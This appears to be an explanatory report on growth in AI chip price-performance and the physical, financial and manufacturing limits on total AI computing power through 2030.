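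The study is still stricter about numerical precision than "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's progress named after its chief executive. Huang's law compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, and its rate of progress is nearly twice the study's.

### What Epoch AI's 49% measures

Epoch AI asked how much performance the average dollar bought, instead of following individual products. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025 it calculated

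performance per dollar = Σ (bit-operations per second × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

where the sums run over 24 chips. Bit-operations per second are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second gets the same score as one that performs 4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations. Shorter numbers therefore raise the score only if speed rises more than in proportion.

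The average weights each chip by how much buyers spend on it, so price-performance jumps when buyers move to a new generation. Nvidia's H100 and H200 accounted for 86% of spending at the end of 2023. Its Blackwell chips accounted for 20% a year later and 79% at the end of 2025. This shift explains why average price-performance barely improved until mid-2024 and then grew rapidly.

The fitted rate of 49% a year is also higher than the average growth from the first quarter to the last. Over those two and three-quarter years, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because growth was fastest in the middle of the series and slower at both ends, with an increase of only 2 to 3% in the final quarter.

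Most of these chips have no public list price. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, the researchers inferred prices from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. They lowered the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but held every other chip's price constant. Nvidia's GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in the last quarter, so the result depends heavily on its estimated price.

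Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and did not sell them directly during this period. Epoch AI valued these chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which excludes the profit an outside buyer would have to cover. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Valuing the chips this way raises the average performance per dollar but doesn't explain its growth. For Nvidia's A100, H100/H200 and Blackwell chips alone, performance per dollar grew by 46% a year from the first quarter to the last, compared with 40% for all chips.

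The treatment of 4-bit arithmetic matters more. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 is 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. The GB300 uses the same processor, and its high score reflects its 4-bit speed. By that score, a dollar spent on GB300s at the end of 2025 bought 2.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s in early 2023, or 48% more each year. For a developer whose model needs 8-bit precision, the gain was only 1.9-fold, or 26% a year.

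Over a longer period, the bit-operation measure gives almost the same rate as the three-year fit. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, and it is roughly 200 times as fast. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective after nine years, a gain of 49% a year.

All of these figures use peak speed, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic units never wait for data. They also exclude the rest of the server, the network and electricity.

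### Where the gains came from

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold rise in the speed at which a single Nvidia chip could run neural networks, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100 of 2022. He attributed the rise to four factors, which multiply to 1,000.

| Source | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16-fold | 40% |
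| Instructions that do more work, mainly matrix operations | 12.5-fold | 37% |
| Better manufacturing, from the 28- to the 5-nanometre generation | 2.5-fold | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | 10% |

AI chips became faster partly by using shorter numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, more than neural networks need, because each output of a network is a sum of thousands of products and small rounding errors partly cancel. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers takes about a sixteenth of the area and energy of one for 32-bit numbers. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values, which would be too coarse for a whole network, so Nvidia's version stores a scale factor for every group of 16 numbers.

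**Matrix units.** Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the inputs. Dally estimated that this overhead takes about 30 picojoules on an older manufacturing process, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. Nvidia's first matrix units, called Tensor Cores, multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third, completing the 64 multiplications and additions in one clock cycle. A single instruction starts so much arithmetic that the overhead falls from twenty times the energy of the arithmetic to roughly a quarter of it.

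**Sparsity.** Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can skip it. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This doubles peak speed, but only for networks whose developers have forced enough numbers to zero without losing too much accuracy. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, counting sparsity adds about ten percentage points to the yearly growth in 16-bit speed.

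Dally's breakdown probably gives manufacturing too little credit. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, 11 times as many. Engineers could not have added so many matrix units without the extra transistors. If we credit manufacturing with the whole 11-fold increase, its share of the gain rises from 13% to 35%. We can't divide the gain uniquely between manufacturing and design, because it depended on having both more transistors and a design that used them.

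The next table avoids part of this problem by comparing all generations at 16-bit precision. These speeds come from Nvidia's specifications and exclude sparsity. The last column instead uses the shortest floating-point format that each chip's hardware supports.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | 16-bit FLOP/s | 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor | Shortest format, FLOP/s per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
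| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 billion | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1,400 | 1,400 (16-bit) |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 billion | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 5,900 | 5,900 (16-bit) |
| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 5,800 | 5,800 (16-bit) |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 12,400 | 25,000 (8-bit) |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 10,800 | 43,000 (4-bit) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 11,900 | 104,000 (4-bit) |

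Matrix units, introduced between the P100 and the V100, quadrupled the work per transistor in a single year. From the V100 to Rubin, speed in each chip's shortest number format rose 280-fold. More transistors contributed a factor of 16, more 16-bit work per transistor a factor of 2, and shorter numbers a factor of almost 9. Rubin's second piece of silicon roughly doubled the transistor count, and the rest of the increase in transistors came from higher density.

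### Gains available only once

Designers cannot keep shortening numbers. They went from 32 bits to 4 in less than a decade, and only three whole-bit lengths remain (3, 2 and 1). A 2-bit number has four possible values, and a 1-bit number has two. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such improvements could continue. Developers may be able to use 2-bit numbers for parts of a network, but shortening numbers further cannot produce another gain comparable to the 16-fold one in Dally's table.

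Most of the possible gain from matrix units has also been achieved. When the overhead uses a quarter as much energy as the arithmetic, eliminating it would save only a fifth of the total. Sparsity could double speed again if three of every four numbers were zero, but accuracy would fall further.

Nvidia also made room for matrix units by cutting back the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often require but AI doesn't. Nvidia's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100, and by 2025 the best chip from its competitor AMD was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's best at 64-bit work. Once a designer has removed most of these circuits, removing the rest frees little space.

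Chipmakers can, by contrast, repeatedly join more pieces of silicon in one package, but this raises speed mainly by adding silicon. Two smaller pieces can cost less than one large one because a single fault ruins less silicon. Otherwise, doubling the silicon in a package roughly doubles its manufacturing cost, so price-performance stays about the same.

### The memory wall

A chip's arithmetic units work on numbers that arrive from separate memory chips, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that can arrive per second. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic grew by 32.5% a year relative to bandwidth, so the amount of arithmetic a chip must do on each byte to stay busy doubled every two and a half years. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

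It matters most when a trained language model writes text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the parameters in use. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, stored in 8 bits each, the chip must read 50 gigabytes per token.

- An H100 reads 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it can read the 50 gigabytes about 67 times a second.
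- Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 10¹¹ operations per token.
- The H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, enough for 20,000 tokens.

Memory limits a single user to 67 tokens per second and leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling the chip's FLOP/s would not raise that speed.

Operators get around this by batching, or reading the parameters once and applying them to many users' requests. With about 300 simultaneous users, the H100 in this example would in principle be fully busy. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports measurements of batching on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 connected Rubin chips. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929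 tokens per second, about 60 times as many, but each user received only 32 per second and could wait more than nine seconds for the first token.

Batching also doesn't help with the cache of intermediate results that the system keeps for all earlier tokens in a conversation, because it has to read each user's cache separately. AI agents depend on memory more than short chats do, since each step of their long sessions adds to the cache. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* points out that training is less affected because developers can process enormous batches.

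According to the same investor's analysis, low-precision computing speed rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, while memory bandwidth rose only 11-fold. The figures suggest that this comparison uses 8-bit numbers for the A100 and 4-bit numbers for Rubin. If so, it exaggerates the imbalance. A 4-bit number takes up half as much memory as an 8-bit one, so Rubin's memory could deliver 22 times as many numbers per second as the A100's, and the gap between computing speed and memory delivery would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 5.

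Faster memory has also been expensive. In 2016, Nvidia switched its data-centre chips to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Bandwidth more than doubled at once, but bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year from 2007 to 2025. At that rate it doubles in nine years, compared with two years for 16-bit speed. A forecaster who applies the growth in FLOP/s per dollar to the cost of running models therefore assumes that operators will keep finding ways around the memory wall.

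*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by academic and industry engineers, says that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. It proposes stacking memory directly on processors and computing inside the memory, with the goal of making AI training and use 1,000 times more efficient in ten years. If speed per watt kept growing 55% a year, as it has since 2007, it would rise only 82-fold in that time. The goal also exceeds the roughly 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues thought conventional circuits had left, so much of the gain would have to come from models that need less computation.

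### Measuring agents instead of FLOP/s

Because memory and connections can matter more than arithmetic, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to measure how well chips run trained models (inference). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It estimates how much of a given workload a chip can handle, in units of one GB300.

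Nexithon Technologies reports that, by the index, a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Connecting chips in groups of 72 instead of 8 accounts for a factor of about 1.9. If that factor also applies to this comparison, larger and faster memory, 4-bit arithmetic and other improvements account for the rest of the tenfold gap, a factor of roughly five.

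A made-up example shows how more memory can have such a large effect. A model's parameters take up 480 gigabytes, and operators spread them evenly over a group of chips. On eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each, the parameters take up 60 gigabytes per chip and leave 20 for users' caches. On eight chips with 270 gigabytes each, as in the B300, they leave 210 per chip. On 72 of those chips, they take up less than 7 gigabytes per chip and leave 263. From the first case to the last, the space for caches on each chip grows 13-fold, while memory per chip grows only 3.4-fold.

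The total capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Their ratio, about 1.8, is the additional gain from chips better suited to agents. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would have missed more than a third of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

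The index estimates performance using a model, but direct tests point in the same direction. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and adds agents until a system can no longer meet its speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports first results of 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. That is a 24-fold gain in energy efficiency, and the gain per chip is 41-fold.

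Such ratios vary too much to serve as a general rate of progress. On another test of coding agents, Nvidia reports that the GB300 outperforms the H200 per megawatt by up to 15-fold for one model and up to 80-fold for another. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300, although its 4-bit speed per chip is only about 2.5 times as high. Nvidia obtained the 30-fold figure at 160 tokens per second per user, a speed at which the GB300 can serve few users. If the target speed were slightly too fast for the GB300, the ratio would be infinite.

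Software and storage can produce gains of similar size without a new chip. In a test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran recorded coding sessions on eight B300s. When the chips used only their own memory, 60% of the work of reading the context repeated earlier calculations. Keeping those results in shared storage raised output 3.7-fold on the same hardware.

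### Whether specialisation runs out

The case for specialised chips became prominent in 2018, when Hennessy and his fellow computer scientist David Patterson made it in their Turing Award lecture. Peake gives their figures in *AI Chip Architectures*. The speed of ordinary processors on a single task had grown by 52% a year in the 1980s, but by 2018 it was growing by 3%. Google's first TPU, built only to run neural networks, processed 29 times as much as an ordinary processor and was 80 times as energy-efficient.

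A year later, Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University argued in *The Accelerator Wall* that such gains would run out. They used datasheets from thousands of chips to model what a given amount of silicon could do at each process node. They then divided each specialised chip's total improvement by the improvement in the underlying silicon, and called the result the return on specialisation. A designer gets a large return by removing everything from a chip that a task doesn't need. But the task still requires a minimum number of operations, and once the chip does little else, further progress needs more or better transistors. If transistors stop improving, the designer also has fewer new options to try.

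Nvidia's chips since 2019 support the argument when precision is held fixed. 16-bit speed per transistor doubled between the A100 and the H100 and has not risen since. Gains in energy efficiency have slowed similarly. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 performs about 2.8 × 10¹² operations per joule and the B300 about 4.1 × 10¹², a gain of 13% a year over three years. The long-run trend for 16-bit speed is 55% a year.

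Nvidia's and AMD's best chips have converged in speed, which is also what we would expect if the main design idea gives a large gain once and later refinements give small ones. In 2017 Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic, because only Nvidia had matrix units. AMD added its own in 2020, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that by 2025 its best chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's.

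Yet AI chips as a whole improved enormously after 2019, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument doesn't rule that out. It assumes the task stays the same, but AI researchers changed the task by training networks that tolerate 4-bit numbers. Engineers also improved memory and the connections between chips, which arithmetic per transistor doesn't measure. These areas probably have more room to improve than arithmetic does. The group of connected chips can grow beyond 72, although each increase helps less once the parameters take up only a small part of every chip's memory.

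The price of an AI chip can also fall without cheaper transistors, because silicon is a small part of it. At Bajarin's estimate of $5.40 per billion transistors, the silicon in an H100 costs about $430, less than 2% of the chip's $30,000 price in 2023. The rest covers memory, packaging, development and Nvidia's profit. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 costs roughly $40,000 and has 2.6 times as many transistors as an H100, so buyers now pay about half as much per transistor even though the transistors are no cheaper to make. This drop accounts for nearly all of the 26% yearly gain in 8-bit price-performance. Competition could lower prices further. If a seller keeps three quarters of the price as gross profit and competition reduces that share to half, the price halves, but this too can happen only once.

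Forecasters should therefore not extend the 49% rate for decades just because it has held since 2016. Over ten years, price-performance would improve 54-fold at that rate, tenfold at the 26% rate for 8-bit arithmetic, and less than twofold at the 5 to 6% rate that better transistors provide. The two higher rates can continue only if new sources of improvement replace shorter numbers and matrix units. For running models, the most likely sources are memory and the connections between chips.

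## What limits the total amount of AI computing power

AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, but the compute used to train the leading language models has grown much faster, mainly because developers buy and connect more chips. Growth at the pace of Moore's law would be 8-fold in six years, whereas Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. This faster growth depends on money, electricity and factories.

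### Several trends under one name

"AI compute" can refer to several quantities with different growth rates. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with Moore's law for comparison.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, in 2023 | about 6-fold | under 5 months |
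| The same, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Electric power of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Transistors per chip under Moore's law | 1.4-fold | 24 months |

Training compute describes a single model, while chip sales cover all the computing power that buyers add in a quarter for training, research and serving users. Total capacity builds up from sales over time. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an earlier Epoch AI estimate that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, so it overstates the recent pace.

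In August 2024, the largest single site had the computing capacity of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By November 2026 the record had reached the equivalent of 1.5 million, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. If the trend of doubling every seven months continued, the record would be about 5.2 million in January 2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI lists for that date is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so only faster expansion of sites already under construction could close the gap.

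### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's from the computing revenue the company reports each quarter. It splits that revenue among chip models using executives' comments to investors, divides each model's share by an estimated price, and converts the resulting number of chips to H100-equivalents. For example, if Nvidia earned $20 billion from B300 chips at $43,000 each, it sold about 465,000 of them. Each has roughly 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they equal about 1.2 million H100s.

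Epoch AI has been able to check its method once against figures from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. To estimate the number of Google's chips, the researchers divide Google's estimated payments to its partner Broadcom by a price per chip estimated from component costs. In *AI chip sales*, Epoch AI says it is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon estimates, which rely largely on indirect evidence.

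An error of the same percentage in every quarter would not change the growth rate. Undercounting only the newest chips would make growth look slower than it was, and the Blackwell comparison suggests an error in that direction for 2025.

Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI reports that this slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. But according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom's shipments of Google chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. The earlier fall from 6-fold to 2.5-fold growth is well supported, but the evidence for a second slowdown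 is weak.

### Leading developers are using up their headroom

Training compute can outgrow chip sales for a while if the leading developers take a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The total was probably still less than half with xAI and the main AI laboratories of Google and Meta included. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

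To illustrate how long this headroom might last, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If chip sales kept rising only 2.5-fold a year, the world total would grow more slowly, and the two companies would need every AI chip in the world by about spring 2029. Either their growth would have to slow before then or supply would have to grow faster.

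### The 2024 estimate for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, the trend at the time. It estimated how large a training run each physical constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
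| Power across several regions | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the cluster | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It expects electrical power to be the first limit on larger runs, followed by the supply of chips. It leaves open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

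Developers are roughly on schedule to reach the 2030 figure. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 100 days at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the 2030 figure is nearly 40 times higher. If the largest site's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach that level around the end of 2029, even without longer runs, shorter number formats or links between sites.

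The supply of chips is growing faster than the study's target requires. The target requires a world supply of about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, assuming that one developer can obtain about a fifth of it. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, two thirds of them in that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total sold will pass 100 million during 2027.

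### Money

Much of the spending comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) at $97 billion in 2020, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Their income has grown much more slowly. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to raise capital expenditure by an average of 80% in 2026, while their revenue grows by 15.5%.

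A company can pay for expansion from its operating cash flow, the money its business brings in before investment. Epoch AI finds that for those four companies and Oracle, operating cash flow has grown 23% a year and capital spending 70%. On these trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter earlier or later depending on where the cash-flow trend starts. Oracle's capital spending had already done so by early 2026, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

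A company that crosses that line can keep building, since all five remain profitable and can borrow or sell shares, but its further growth then depends on investors. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*.

So far investors have been willing to finance AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced the project. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest protected part and 8.5% on the unprotected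 part, whose lenders are also repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deal supports this for the next year or two, but 87% of the money came with a guarantee from Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the same boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic's payments, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's own business would all suffer at the same time.

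The size of the economy sets a firmer limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the boom. If hyperscaler spending kept growing 70% a year from $777 billion, it would reach $6.5 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of current US GDP.

Analysts expect AI spending to grow far less than that. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast of $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in every year to 2030, which is almost no growth. But analysts' recent forecasts have been much too low. Their consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The forecast for later years may be flat only because analysts hesitate to extrapolate.

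### Electric power and construction time

The 2024 study calculated the power for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from a model that Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, so the whole run drew 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much computation. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed fourfold, 8-bit arithmetic would halve it, and training for three times as long would cut it to a third. Together these changes would reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or 6 gigawatts.

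Later estimates are similar. A white paper by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, forecasts that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a 2025 projection that the leading system will need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. That cost now looks too low, since Huang has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, 9 gigawatts would cost $450 billion.

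Generating the electricity adds little to that bill. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $0.9 billion per gigawatt, roughly 2% of Huang's figure. The difficulty is how long it takes to get the power. In the United States, new transmission lines typically take about ten years, the wait to connect a power plant to the grid has averaged five years, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid part of the wait by building gas or solar plants beside the data centre, which can be built in less than two years, though gas plants may also need new pipelines.

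The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt. If their power draw keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 gigawatts, the study's upper estimate for one campus, in late 2028. To use more power than that, developers would probably have to spread a training run over several regions.

Companies plan to increase their power use faster than the study projected. It estimated that all US data centres for AI would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030, with the largest company controlling a third. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If it succeeds, it will reach the roughly 10 gigawatts projected for the largest company about three years early. In an interview summarised in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel says he thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year and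 that memory and logic chips will be tighter limits than power by 2030. The study estimated that power would be a tighter limit than chips, but also expected power to be easier to expand because more companies supply it.

### Packaging and memory

Before an AI chip can be used, a manufacturer must join its processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called packaging. TSMC does this for Nvidia with a process called CoWoS, which mounts both on a piece of silicon that connects them. Packaging needs its own factories, specialised equipment and trained staff, so a shortage of packaging capacity can delay finished chips even when there are plenty of processors.

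TSMC's CoWoS capacity was about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and was projected to reach 35,000 a month by the end of 2024. TSMC planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. Forecasts of growth in high-bandwidth memory were similar, at 45 to 60% a year. From this, the 2024 study projected that the number of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100% a year. If each square millimetre of silicon also becomes 1.35 times as fast every year, total computing power grows 1.8-fold to 2.7-fold a year. The observed 2.5-fold growth in sales is near the top of that range, so packaging and memory have expanded at close to the fastest rate the study projected.

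Part of the growth in memory for AI chips came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory for phones and computers. Manufacturers cannot keep converting these lines indefinitely, and only three companies now supply most of the world's memory. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank Jefferies think supply constraints are giving these companies unprecedented power over prices. Expensive memory slows growth even without an absolute shortage, because each dollar buys fewer complete chips.

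### Chip factories

Production of AI chips could grow quickly because it began with a small share of chip factories' capacity. The 2 million H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2024 needed about 5% of TSMC's capacity at its 5-nanometre node. TSMC could make more AI chips without building new factories by making fewer phone and computer processors.

This source of growth is temporary. TSMC's total wafer capacity had grown by 8% a year over the previous decade, and the study expected the capacity of its most advanced nodes to grow by 5 to 20% a year. Suppose this advanced capacity grows by 15% a year, while AI's use of it starts at 5% in 2024 and the number of wafers used doubles every year. AI chips would then take nearly half of the capacity in 2028 and all of it around the end of 2029. If AI's wafer use grew by 65% a year instead, its share would be about a fifth in 2028 and would not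 reach half until after 2030.

From then on, the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as TSMC and its competitors built factories. The study estimated that wafer capacity might grow by 27% a year if TSMC raised its investment by 50% a year. If chips also became 1.35 times as fast per unit of area each year, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

Money is less of an obstacle to building chip factories than to building data centres. A factory that makes 50,000 wafers a month at the newest nodes costs about $30 billion, which is less than a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost. But TSMC has to commit to building factories years before it knows whether demand will last, and it would be left with idle ones if AI companies cut their orders.

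### Delays inside a very large cluster

Even with unlimited chips, a developer could not make one training run arbitrarily large. Training processes data in batches and adjusts the model after each one, so each batch can start only when the previous one has finished. Within a batch, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards.

On a server with eight chips, one matrix multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including the exchange of results between chips. Each layer needs eight in sequence, or 110 microseconds. A hypothetical model with 1,000 layers shows what this implies:

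1. Each batch takes at least 0.11 seconds, so nine months allow about 215 million batches.
2. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model sees 1.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens.
3. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it should have about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
4. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 5 × 10³¹ FLOP in total.

Larger clusters have longer delays because chips in many servers have to exchange results. This raises the time per layer to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit in this example to 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still 20 times the study's estimate for 2030. The distance between data centres matters little, because they need to exchange updates only once per batch and a signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre linking centres across the United States.

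Efficiency could fall sooner. Longterm Wiki summarises a separate Epoch AI paper, which found that on existing hardware, moving data starts to take longer than arithmetic in training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and put the absolute limit near 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The lower figure is only four times what Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days. Developers can raise both limits by linking more chips directly, or by enlarging batches until extra data in a batch stops helping. Delays from moving data limit the largest single run but not the total supply of computing power, because separate models and users' requests can run independently.

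### The argument for a slowdown between 2028 and 2030

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) begins with the machines that train leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. Developers used about 100,000 H100s in 2024, and Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The Abilene system would have 160 times the computing speed of the GPT-4 system, an increase of about 3.55-fold a year over four years. Nesov's forecast put Abilene's computing power at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI used its site data to project 1 million for November 2026.

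The cost of these training systems rises 2.35-fold a year. From roughly $25 billion in 2026, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, computing power can grow only through better price-performance, which he assumed improves 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

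The same method can be applied to the whole market with newer figures. If spending grows 70% a year and price-performance grows 49%, the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales. The match is partly luck, because hyperscalers' spending also covers land, buildings and ordinary servers. The table shows how fast the computing power of new chips would grow if spending growth slowed to the recent growth rate of operating cash flow, or to that of the economy, assumed to be 3%. The lower rows use the 26% yearly gain for fixed 8-bit arithmetic and the 5 to 6% gain from better transistors alone.

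| Yearly gain in price-performance | Spending grows 70% | Spending grows 23% | Spending grows 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 26% | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5.5% | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |

In the top row, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years before the slowdown and more than five after it. If only transistors improved, it would take almost 28 years. The top row's figure for after the slowdown may be too low, because hardware progress would also slow if Wright's law holds.

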